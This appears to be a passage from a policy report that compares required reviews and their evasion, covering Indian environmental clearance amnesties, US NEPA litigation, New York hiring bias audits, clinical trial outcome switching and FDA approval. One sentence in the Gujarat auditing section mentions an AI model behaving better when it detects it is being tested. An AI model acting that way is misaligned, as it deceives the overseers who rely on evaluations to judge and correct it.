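The public-interest reasoning fits the 2017 amnesty poorly. The amnesty was open to private quarries as well as hospitals, and more than two-thirds of the first 207 applications were for mines. The court stressed that the scheme was closed and strictly supervised, but it did not identify a public interest that set all these projects apart from other violations.

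In practice, the ruling benefits developers that had already applied. The court struck down the memorandum only for the future, so existing clearances remain valid unless someone challenges them individually. The authorities must decide pending applications and may reconsider those they rejected solely because of the earlier court orders. They may not accept new applications under either scheme. The ministry may not grant late clearances through administrative orders again, although it can still issue a proper notification. The Supreme Court kept its own power to approve individual projects.

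Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III restores rule and exception* (2026) called the relief "more generous than the doctrine strictly allows". Experts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court restrains Centre from issuing fresh post-facto green clearances* (2026) saw the ruling as a significant but partial correction that left room for environmental damage.

### The case for sparing finished buildings

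The public projects at risk in November 2025 were 24 central government projects worth about 83 billion rupees and 29 state projects worth about 112 billion. They included a 962-bed hospital in Odisha, an airport in Karnataka and plants for treating industrial waste water. According to Gavai, the law would have permitted all of them, and they lacked only the formal clearance. Demolishing a hospital and rebuilding it with clearance would cause more pollution than leaving it standing.

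Demolition can also punish people who did nothing wrong, such as patients, factory workers, and families who have bought flats. Sometimes it would not restore the environment either. In Mumbai, the city had filled in a century-old lake and turned it into a park. The Supreme Court refused to order the lake's restoration because that would have meant felling the mature trees that had grown there since.

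These are good reasons to keep a particular building, but they become stronger as construction advances. A stop order does little harm to the developer or the public when only the ground has been cleared, but a developer that hurries and finishes can point to residents and employees who would be harmed. The 2026 court insisted that nobody may build first and then claim clearance because the building is complete, yet it cited completed and half-completed public works as a reason for leniency.

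Courts can let a building stand and still penalize its developer. In an earlier case, Goel Ganga Developers had built more in Pune than its clearance allowed. The Supreme Court let the buildings stand to protect the buyers, but ordered the company to pay one billion rupees or 10% of the project's cost, whichever was higher. It also barred the company from building more on the site and ordered refunds with interest.

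When the developer is the state, even a large fine comes from taxpayers. The court therefore recommended that future amnesties hold individual officials responsible. Under amendments in force since April 2024, a head of department can face a penalty of one month's basic salary for such a violation, unless they can show they took due care.

### How expected forgiveness changes the decision to build

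Before breaking ground, a developer can compare the cost of waiting with the likely cost of starting illegally. Let V be the value of starting now, and p the chance that the authorities act. If they do, they grant late clearance for a fee F with probability q, or else close and demolish the project, which costs the developer L. Starting early pays if

V > p × [q × F + (1 − q) × L]

Suppose an office building costs one billion rupees and starting six months early is worth 60 million. A six-month wait is realistic, since the Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that 54 of the 56 projects it examined from those cleared in 2012 got their clearance late, with an average delay of 184 days. Assume also that the authorities have a 20% chance of acting, that demolition would cost the developer the whole billion, and that the fee is 1% of the project's cost, as under the 2021 memorandum.

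| Chance of forgiveness if caught | Expected cost of starting early | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 million rupees | Wait |
| 50% | 101 million rupees | Wait |
| 90% | 21.8 million rupees | Start |
| 100% | 2 million rupees | Start |

The developer does better by starting early once it thinks the chance of forgiveness exceeds about 71%. If it is certain of forgiveness, it can even report itself, pay a halved fee of five million and still come out ahead. (The example leaves out the cost of repairing damage, and the time lost if officials stop the work.)

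The statutory penalties would not change this calculation much. Since April 2024, the maximum for a company has been 1.5 million rupees plus 100,000 for each day of violation, or about 20 million for six months. The earlier law allowed up to five years in prison, but Rahul Choudhary, an environmental lawyer, told Mongabay-India in 2020 that the ministry would have "nothing to show" if anyone asked what action it had taken against violators. The 10% payment in the Goel Ganga case would deter the imaginary developer if it were certain to be caught, since 100 million exceeds 60 million. With a 20% chance of being caught, the expected payment would be only 20 million, and the developer would still start early.

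The formula also leaves out a benefit of amnesties. The ministry argued that leaving violators "unregulated and unchecked" would do more damage than bringing them into the system, where officials can impose conditions. A one-time surprise amnesty could bring them in without encouraging anyone to build early, because violators would have decided to build before they knew about it. But India's developers had seen extensions or amnesties under both the 1994 and the 2006 rules, so by 2021 few were probably surprised.

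The repeat applicants and the tribunal's complaint about Maharashtra suggest that some developers built early because they expected forgiveness, but nobody has counted how many projects would have waited under a stricter policy. Some of the small mines in Tamil Nadu had opened before they needed clearance, so expected forgiveness can't explain why those mines opened.

The 2026 judgment should make developers less confident of an amnesty, because the ministry can no longer offer another one by memo. A hospital or airport authority might still reasonably expect one, since the court has described the kind of public interest that could justify it. Developers will also watch whether the ministry issues another notification.

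### Splitting a project to stay under the threshold

A developer can also try to avoid the review without openly breaking the rule. Most countries require assessments only for projects above a certain size, and in India the threshold for most building projects has been 20,000 square metres of floor space. A company that plans three neighbouring towers of 15,000 square metres each needs clearance for the combined 45,000 square metres. If it presents them as three separate projects, perhaps under three subsidiaries, each falls below the threshold.

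Splitting a project leaves less evidence than building without clearance. Officials see three small projects that appear exempt, and they have to discover that the projects share an owner, an access road or a construction schedule. Splitting resembles the way New York employers can decide that their own software falls outside the law, except that a planning office could at least compare the three applications.

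A developer can also split a project over time by starting small and then expanding. In *Keystone Realtors*, a case discussed in the 2026 judgment, a housing project grew past the threshold and was complete by the time the court ruled. The court upheld a deposit of 10 million rupees and told experts to bring the project's impact as close as possible to the level envisaged in the clearance.

One remedy is to lower the threshold. India had exempted mines under five hectares from assessment, and in *Deepak Kumar v State of Haryana* (2012), campaigners accused officials of dividing larger quarrying areas into plots below that size to avoid it. The Supreme Court ordered that these small leases also get clearance, and the ministry wrote this into its rules in 2016. The change closed the loophole but also put many existing small mines in violation, including those in Tamil Nadu.

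Another remedy is to count related projects together. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland because its size thresholds for activities such as peat extraction ignored the combined effect of neighbouring projects. American courts ask whether each part of a project would make sense without the others. Both approaches are harder to evade than a fixed size threshold, but they require an official or a judge to look beyond the single application.

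### Lawsuits by outsiders in the United States

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, makes federal agencies responsible for environmental review. A private project needs a NEPA review only if it depends on a federal decision, such as a permit or a grant. For types of action that rarely do significant harm, the agency can apply a "categorical exclusion" and skip detailed study. If it is unsure whether the effects will be significant, it writes a short environmental assessment, and if it expects significant effects, it writes a full environmental impact statement. NEPA requires the agency to consider the harm but allows it to approve the project anyway.

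People whom a project would harm can ask a federal court to cancel the approval or halt the work, and environmental groups often sue on behalf of their members. The law contains no fines, but the threat of a lawsuit can be powerful even before a judge rules, because banks may hesitate to finance a project that could lose its permit.

Nobody has calculated a performance rate for NEPA. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an estimate that about 95% of reviews were categorical exclusions, under 5% were assessments and under 1% were full statements. Most agencies did not routinely count the first two kinds. The percentages cover only the reviews that agencies did, so they don't show how often an agency acted without one.

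The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA, examined 1,276 full statements completed between 2010 and 2018 and found that they took a median of 3.5 years and an average of 4.5. Lawsuits can add several more years. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, studied 387 NEPA cases that appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the agency's review and the end of the case, and the agencies won about 80% of the time. The institute sees this as evidence of needless delay, but agencies may win often because they expect to be sued and prepare their reviews carefully, and most projects never reach an appeals court.

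Outsiders can sue in India too, and campaigners brought the challenge to the ministry's two schemes. But an American agency has to make a formal decision before a covered project can go ahead, so opponents have something to challenge before construction. In many of the Indian cases, judges saw the project only after it was built.

American judges are also reluctant to undo a finished project. The Dakota Access oil pipeline began operating in 2017 without a full impact statement for its crossing under a reservoir on the Missouri River. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court agreed that the government should have prepared one. The court cancelled the permission for the crossing but overturned a lower court's order to shut down the pipeline, which kept operating.

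Recent reforms aim to make reviews faster and harder to challenge. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of one year for an assessment and two years for a full statement, limited the length of both documents, and let developers go to court when an agency is late. Under a 2025 law, a developer can pay an extra fee to get a full statement within a year. The same year, the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations, leaving agencies to rely on their own procedures.

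In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the grounds for suing over environmental reviews in its decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had rejected the government's impact statement, which ran to more than 3,600 pages, partly because it had not adequately examined the effects of extra drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to study those separate projects, and that judges should give agencies substantial deference over how much detail to include. It added that a flaw in a statement does not automatically justify cancelling an approval if there is no reason to think a better statement would have led the agency to reject the project. The dispute was about the content of an existing statement, so an agency that skips a required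 one still risks losing in court.

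## Reviews that are done but test little

When officials punish a missing review but not a poor one, the cheapest way to comply is to buy a document that looks like a review. Suppose 40 of 100 factories pay for a thorough safety test, and a new law threatens the other 60 with closure until they file a report. The 60 buy the cheapest report that officials will accept, which tests nothing. The share of factories with a review rises from 40% to 100%, but the share of reviews that test anything falls from 100% to 40%. If some of the original 40 then see that the cheap report is enough and switch to it, fewer factories will be tested than before the law.

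Most studies of real reviews look at a single point in time, so they can't show quality falling as a larger share of required reviews gets done. But they show how little a review can test and still count as done, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat helps explain why.

### What New York's bias audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every New York bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, as one report can cover several tools or jobs.

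The results depended heavily on which data the auditor used. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. New York lets auditors pool these records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit with data on few or none of its own applicants. Reports posted by the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

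Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so men and women would score alike on average whatever the real tool does. In others, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Even an audit of real applicants may measure the wrong thing. For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules compare how often members of each group score above the median. Employers set their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 30 scorers, and 20 are men and 10 are women, the ratio for women getting an interview is 0.5.

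In 83% of the audits, the auditor also left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below the regulators' threshold of 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

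Many of the audits reported unfavorable results, with 53% showing at least one impact ratio below 0.8. One auditor also judged whether tools passed or failed, but the researchers found no published report in which it had failed one. Clients may have kept the failures private.

Annual renewal added less new evidence than one might expect. Of the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13, and some of those appeared to reuse data from the period covered by the 2023 report.

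### Environmental studies that passed with defects

India's environmental clearance has a gate, and most developers in the national auditor's sample waited for it. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India examined 352 projects that had received clearance between 2008 and 2012 and found that 7% had begun construction or operation beforehand. (The true share of early starters was probably higher, because the sample left out projects that never got clearance.)

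The impact studies behind the clearances were less reassuring. *Process of grant of Environment Clearance* (2016), a chapter of the same audit by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, draws on the files of 216 projects cleared between 2011 and July 2015. Twenty were building projects that needed neither an impact study nor a public consultation, which leaves 196.

| What the auditor examined | Projects in sample | Projects with defects | Share |
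|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the study followed its terms of reference | 196 | 55 | 28% |
| Whether the study had the prescribed structure | 196 | 50 | 26% |
| Public consultation | 196 | 62 | 32% |
| Monitoring by third parties after clearance | 352 | 201 | 57% |
| Monitoring by the developer after clearance | 352 | 71 | 20% |

The auditor's own figures for the first two rows are 25% and 23%, because it kept the 20 building projects in the total.

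Some of these defects undermine the whole study. An impact study needs baseline data, which describe the air, water and soil before the project changes them. For one coal mine in Madhya Pradesh, the consultants used baseline data more than four years old. For a group of mines in Jharkhand, they measured water, noise and soil for one month instead of three. The ministry cleared another coal mine, in Chhattisgarh, without mentioning the objections that residents and local leaders had raised.

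Other defects may be clerical. In 21 of the 62 cases of irregular consultation, the auditor objected that newspaper advertisements or press clippings were missing from the file, though the hearing itself may have gone well.

The figures show that many poor studies got past the expert committees, but not how many the committees rejected, because every project in the sample had received clearance. The ministry replied that consultants certify that their studies follow the terms of reference, and the committee then examines the studies. The auditor objected that this reply only described the procedure.

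In 60 of the 152 projects where the auditor could judge, developers also fell short of promises they had made at public hearings. At Chandigarh airport, the developer had promised to treat waste water but installed a plant with a capacity of 600,000 litres a day instead of 930,000. The ministry was unlikely to notice, since it had filled 15 of its 41 posts for scientists to monitor clearance conditions. In the previous two years, it had imposed no penalties for breaking those conditions.

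### Trials that change what they measure

Researchers who register a clinical trial name its primary outcome, the main result they intend to measure. Registration helps only if they keep to that outcome. If a drug does nothing and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant.

Many published studies depart from their registered plans. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a systematic review, combined 70 articles that compared the registered plans and publications of 6,314 studies, nearly all medical. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. The articles' results varied so much that a new article might plausibly find anything from 10% to 68%. A more recent count, *Discrepancies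 between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, found major discrepancies in 26.7% of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology.

In one trial, for example, the researchers registered sharpness of vision after six months as their primary outcome but published the share of participants who became short-sighted within three years. Researchers can have good reasons for such a change, and it does little harm if they disclose it. But the systematic review estimated that only 4% to 19% of the studies with a changed outcome disclosed a change.

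It is less clear how much these changes distort medicine. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) found a changed primary outcome in 130 of 389 trials, and those trials reported effects 16% larger on average than the other trials. Without the trials that compared more than two groups, the difference shrank to about 4% and could have been due to chance. The systematic review estimated that 49% to 66% of outcome changes favoured a statistically significant result, so many did not.

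Chen and colleagues also found registrations that could not have constrained the researchers. Of 559 published trials they checked, 92 were registered only after the trial was over. Another 74 were registered without a clear primary outcome, so readers could not tell whether the researchers had changed it.

Some evidence goes against the idea that requiring reviews makes them worse. *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2015) found inconsistent primary outcomes in 34% of trials in journals that required registration and 58% in journals that did not. With only 71 trials, the difference was barely statistically significant, and stricter journals may attract more careful researchers.

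### Why poor reviews survive

In New York the employer chooses and pays its auditor, and in India the developer hires the consultants who write the impact study. A reviewer who depends on the client for future work has a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence of how much this matters comes from Gujarat, although it concerns factories already in operation. The state requires heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who is supposed to measure their pollution three times a year. A factory that submits no audit risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. For particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, whereas the engineers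 found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

Many of the auditors probably had not taken all the measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but the researchers estimated a proper one would cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The imaginary factories did much the same when there was a severe penalty for having no audit and cheap audits were for sale.

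Gujarat already had safeguards against false audit reports. Auditors needed certification, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But when researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from cutting the financial tie between auditors and factories. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more pollution under the new one, so dishonest individuals were not the whole problem. About 70% of factories submitted an audit under either system, so counting completed audits would not have revealed the difference.

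Conflicts of interest cannot explain everything. Researchers who register a trial do not hire a reviewer, yet about a third of them depart from the plans they registered.

Laws often specify a document more precisely than the test behind it. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules do specify a table of impact ratios, so any audit that contains one looks complete. Similarly, India did not require a study of a project's combined effects with neighbouring projects, and most reports in the national auditor's sample did not contain one.

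But more detailed instructions would not be enough. Indian developers receive written terms of reference for each study, and more than a quarter of the studies departed from them. In 28 of the projects, the consultants were not accredited for that kind of project, although the ministry had announced that from July 2010 it would stop considering reports by unregistered consultants.

Poor reviews also persist because few people repeat the work. Some of New York's published audits contained selection rates that did not match the applicant numbers in the same table, an error anyone could have found by division. In Gujarat, the regulator thought the audits too unreliable to use and barely read them. Factory owners asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator never followed up on them, but they lost. Auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly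 on the day, much as an AI model may behave better when it detects a test.

### What others can do with a weak review

Supporters of these duties can reply that a poor review is better than none because it leaves a record others can check. Clinical trials are the clearest example. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the outcomes the researchers had specified before the trial began, and accepted any change the paper disclosed.

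The team found undisclosed discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. This share is far more than a third because the team also counted secondary outcomes, which researchers change more often. It sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials and posted its working online. Without the registrations and earlier plans, nobody outside the trials could have known that the outcomes had changed.

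Getting the errors corrected was harder. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to disclose such changes, but they published only 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* published 80% of those it received, after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter. The team had spent between one and seven hours assessing each trial, which is a lot of work for volunteers to keep up. Giving peer reviewers the registration details may not help either. The systematic review cites an experiment in which journals did this, with no detectable effect on discrepancies.

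Outsiders have made use of weak reviews in other cases too. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate how much the missing applicants mattered because New York requires audits to report their number. India's national auditor worked largely from the ministry's own files, and the ministry responded with a circular telling its officials to revalidate their data and specify clearance conditions more clearly, according to Down To Earth's *MoEF&CC issues recommendations to improve environment clearance and monitoring process*.

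Until someone checks it, a weak review can mislead people who would have been more cautious without one. One vendor announced that its bias audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The published version of the audit did not appear to state how many applicants were in each group or whether the calculation had left anyone out.

The record also has to last long enough for someone to check it. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of each entry, which let Goldacre's team see what researchers had planned before a trial began. New York's employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their study because it disappeared from its website before they had saved a proper copy.

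## Why reviews are skipped: costs, penalties and capacity compared

An employer, a general, a drug company and a quarry owner each have to decide whether to do a review that the law requires. Presumably they compare the cost of doing it with the likely cost of skipping it. Writing this comparison as a formula helps explain why laws with very large fines can have little effect.

### A rule for the decision

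If a party considers only its own costs and benefits, it does the review when

C + D + b × B < s × S + g × G

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Direct cost of the review, such as an auditor's fee |
| D | Cost of the delay while the party waits for the review |
| b | Chance that the review finds something unwelcome |
| B | Cost of that finding, such as a redesign |
| s | Chance that officials penalise a party that skips the review |
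| S | Size of the penalty |
| g | Chance that the gate holds against a party that skipped |
| G | What the party loses if the gate holds |

The left side is the cost of doing the review, and the right side is the expected cost of skipping it. All the values are the party's own guesses, so a fine it has never heard of adds nothing to the right side.

Suppose the law requires a company to safety-test a new heater before selling it. In this hypothetical case, the test costs $200,000, and waiting for it costs $300,000 in lost sales. The test also has a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would cost $2 million to fix, which adds an expected $200,000. The total expected cost of testing is $700,000.

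| What may happen if the company skips the test | Chance | Expected cost of skipping | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government fines it $50 million | 0.1% | $50,000 | Skip |
| The government fines it $50 million | 2% | $1 million | Test |
| Shops refuse the heater, which costs it $1 million | 90% | $900,000 | Test |
| Shops refuse the heater, which costs it $1 million | 50% | $500,000 | Skip |

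The fine is 50 times the loss from the shops' refusal, but it deters the company much less if the government hardly ever imposes it. Officials would have to fine more than 1.4% of violators, 14 times the share in the top row, to change the company's decision. Every fine takes an investigation and possibly a court case, whereas a shopkeeper only has to ask for a certificate. The bottom row shows that a gate also fails if people often let products through, as India's government did when it kept offering late clearance.

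The company may also comply only on paper. If officials accept a $20,000 report that tests nothing and arrives overnight, the report is worth buying even though fines are rare, because it costs less than the expected fine of $50,000.

B can be negative, because some parties want to hear bad news. A defence ministry would rather learn early that a missile is unlawful than pay for one it can't use.

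The formula also covers lack of capacity and unclear wording. A ministry without weapons lawyers faces a high C, and a vague definition lowers s because officials will struggle to prove that the duty applied. But the formula assumes that somebody makes the comparison, so it doesn't cover a hospital doctor who forgets a reporting deadline.

### Why companies rarely skip drug approval

In the United States, a company generally may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The company tests the drug on animals, then must clear it with the agency before giving it to people. Early human trials test for basic toxicity, and later ones test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients with the disease. The company submits all the results, and the agency decides whether to approve the drug. The company must prove its case at each stage, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale*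 (2023) explains, and the FDA can inspect its data and processes at will.

Nobody seems to have published how often legally required drug reviews are done, but the nearest figure suggests the rate is very high. When the FDA issued guidance on unapproved drugs in 2006, it estimated that they made up less than 2% of prescribed drugs, according to the trade magazine Drug Topics. The estimate is old, and it covers drugs on the market rather than decisions to skip a review.

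Most of these exceptions were old products. The FDA's 2003 *Questions and Answers on the Unapproved Drug Compliance Policy Guide (CPG)* explains that many drugs were already on sale when Congress tightened the law, and that the agency lacked the resources to pursue them all. One was levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine that over 15 million Americans were taking when the FDA decided it needed approval. The agency gave manufacturers four years to obtain it, because removing the drug at once would have done more harm than leaving it on sale. The argument for sparing India's unapproved hospitals is similar, but levothyroxine's makers still had to pass the full review.

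Drug reviews reliably get done even though they are expensive. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that most of the cost comes from the experiments a company must run before the agency decides. These experiments cost far more than a bias audit or an entry in a trial registry, but companies run them because they can't legally sell the drug without approval.

Parties outside the FDA also help keep unapproved drugs off the market. Insurers generally pay only for products on their lists of recognised drugs, so a company selling an unapproved one would struggle to find customers. The AI Now Institute describes doctors, insurers and whistleblowers as a second line of defence where the FDA's process has not been rigorous enough.

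The FDA also knows what to look for. A new drug is a particular molecule that the agency knows about before the first human trial, and researchers have established ways to measure common dangers such as liver damage. Companies also have to keep returning to the agency. Carpenter and Ezell note that the newest drugs earn the most, partly because of patents, so even a company with several successful products needs the regulator's goodwill for the next one.

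The agency takes its own deadlines for drug applications seriously too. According to one FDA compliance report, staff issued every clinical inspection summary for these applications by the agreed date. In the same period, the agency sent 42 preliminary notices about possible violations of the trial registry rules, although thousands of overdue trials appeared to have broken them. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the review of their applications, and they would complain loudly if it were late.

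Once a drug is on sale, the same companies become much less reliable about completing studies. The FDA often asks for further studies after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of 85 such commitments for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 (31%) and submitted another eight studies for review. Some of the others may have needed more than five years. Still, a company that has just completed the trials for approval almost certainly has the skill to run another, but it has lost its main reason to hurry because it is already selling the drug.

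### The same agency with a weaker gate

E-cigarettes show that a legal power to block sales does not always keep unauthorized products off the market. Under a 2009 law, a manufacturer needs the FDA's authorization to sell a new tobacco product, including an e-cigarette. In *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025*, Schoute, Kittle and colleagues (2026) compared scanner data from stores with the agency's list of authorized products and estimated that 69.4% of sales by value were of unauthorized products. They had no data from vape shops or websites, where the share may be higher. Some of the unauthorized products may have had an application pending or refused, so the figure does not show how many manufacturers applied.

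According to GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026), Americans could buy more than 6,000 types of e-cigarette, and the FDA had authorized 39 of them. The Justice Department took fewer than 20 enforcement actions a year from 2022 to 2024 and about 58 in 2025, after states began reporting sellers. In May the FDA (2026) said it was concentrating on the most deceptive and dangerous products and the worst offenders. That is sensible for a small enforcement staff, but ordinary sellers can infer from it that their risk is low.

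A convenience store can sell an e-cigarette without involving a doctor or an insurer, so nobody else is likely to stop the sale. Many manufacturers also have reason to expect that a review would go against them. Schoute and colleagues found that authorized products made up 93.1% of sales of tobacco-flavoured products but none of the sales of fruit, sweet and similar flavours, because the FDA had authorized only tobacco and menthol products. A company with a fruit-flavoured product would probably gain nothing by applying, and it can sell the product anyway.

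### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Scope | Visibility | Deadline | Sanction | Gate | After-the-fact approval | Reviewer capacity | Performance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring audits, New York City | Employer decides | Public posting, but no central list | Within the year before use | Daily fines, little enforcement | None | No approval needed | Private auditors who need vendors' data | Unknown; 18 audits found for 391 employers |
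| Weapons reviews | State decides | Mostly secret | From first study to entry into service | None | Internal, in some states | No outside approval needed | Probably scarce in small states | Unknown; about 10% of treaty parties have a known procedure |
| Trial registration, US | Law decides | Public registry | 21 days after first patient enrols | Daily fines, never imposed | Many journals | Registry accepts late entries | Little needed | 88% of registered trials |
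| Trial results, US | Law decides | Public registry | Usually a year after main data collection | Daily fines, never imposed | Weak; funders can withhold grants | Registry accepts late results | Strong in large sponsors, weaker in small ones | About 40% |
| Environmental clearance, India | Lists and size thresholds | Poor for projects that never apply | Before construction | Fines, closure or demolition, often avoided | Permit, but building can start without it | Repeated amnesties | Hired consultants, understaffed ministry | Unknown; 7% of sampled cleared projects started early |
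| Environmental review, US | Federal agency decides | Full statements public, smaller reviews poorly counted | Before the agency's decision | No fines; courts can cancel approval | Federal permit or funding | Courts may leave finished projects running | Agency staff, often slow | Unknown |
| New drugs, US | Law decides | Regulator sees the trials | Before sale | Fines or removal from sale | FDA, insurers and doctors | Grace periods, mostly for old drugs | Large companies, regulator partly funded by fees | Probably over 98% of prescribed drugs in 2006 |
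| E-cigarettes, US | Law decides | Products visible in shops | Before sale | Fines, seizure or prosecution, all rare | FDA, with little help from shops | Many stay on sale without it | Varies by manufacturer | Unknown; 31% of tracked sales authorized |

The figures in the last column measure different things, such as registered trials, prescribed drugs and dollars of sales, so ranking the regimes by them would be a mistake. The table also has no rate for regimes where the party judges its own case or keeps the review secret. If those regimes perform worst, the known rates make required reviews look more reliable than they are.

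The trial reporting rules carry some of the largest fines in the table, yet sponsors still report most results late. Drug approval comes closest to full compliance, and several independent groups help keep unapproved drugs off the market. This pattern fits the formula, but it could also fit other theories.

### Large penalties and likely penalties

The right side of the formula comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. To someone indifferent to risk, a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine is as bad as a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine. Catching offenders costs money but raising the fine does not, so a government might save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them severely.

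The American trial rules look like an extreme version of this policy. Becker thought the policy might fail, partly because judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is harsh. The FDA's reluctance to start a long legal fight over a late upload may have a similar cause. Becker also cites US studies of seven serious crimes, which found that the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the size of the punishment. In his theory, this means criminals like taking risks. For a company or university, a simpler explanation might be that people ignore dangers that seem remote.

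Deterrence explains fairly well why the FDA's warning letters changed the behavior of the sponsors that received them but hardly any others. A letter makes a fine much more likely for the recipient and barely changes the odds for other sponsors.

Deterrence is worse at explaining why so many sponsors report without a letter. If the expected fine is close to zero, a sponsor that cares only about fines should report nothing, but about 40% of results arrive on time. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, suggest one reason. Governments have limited time to make decisions, so they tend to follow an established rule instead of recalculating whether doing so benefits them. The same is probably true of a large drug company, where reporting results is somebody's routine job. Some sponsors presumably also report because they think they should.

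### Unable or unwilling

Chayes and Chayes argued that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They blamed noncompliance on unclear wording, limited capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after states signed it, only about half the members had fully met a requirement to report their annual use of certain chemicals. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries, which generally could not comply without technical help, so punishing them would not have taught them how to collect the data.

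Clinical trials provide some support for this view. The big improvement in on-time reporting came between 2013 and 2019, when the government clarified which trials the law covered but had not yet issued a formal notice of noncompliance. Large sponsors also report far more punctually than small ones, which is hard to explain if fines are what matter, because both face the same fines.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that high compliance may only mean that a treaty requires little. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts to learn whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She hears few mistakes and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestras have switched to easier music. States can likewise comply without enforcement if they choose treaties that require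 little more than they would have done anyway.

Downs and colleagues model two countries that agree to cut tariffs. The deeper the cut, the more each country gains by cheating, so the threatened punishment has to grow. In their example, a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods can sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to end cooperation permanently can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

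Their objection also applies to comparing trial registration with results reporting. Registering a trial is easier, so sponsors would probably do it more reliably than they report results even if journals required neither. The surge in registrations around the journals' 2005 deadline is better evidence that the journals' requirement mattered, because registering had not suddenly become easier.

Downs and colleagues also doubt that incapacity explains most violations. In several fishing agreements, the frequent violators were rich countries that could have monitored their own fleets. The missing follow-up studies on approved drugs suggest the same, as do the overdue results that sponsors produce three weeks after a letter. However, Chayes and Chayes could reply that a letter may work as a reminder rather than a threat. The evidence on letters can't settle this, because each letter both reminds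 the sponsor of the duty and mentions the penalty.

*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) makes a cleaner comparison, between two rules meant to stop oil tankers from deliberately releasing oil at sea. One limited how much oil a crew could discharge, and the other required owners to install equipment that reduced the need to discharge it. Obeying either rule cost money, and both applied to the same countries over the same period. Owners complied with the equipment rule far more often than crews complied with the discharge limit.

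Inspecting a ship's tanks in port is easier than watching its crew in the middle of the ocean. Port officials could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Downs and colleagues cite an estimate that one day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Much as in the heater example, a modest loss that officials could impose on the spot had more effect than the usual penalties.

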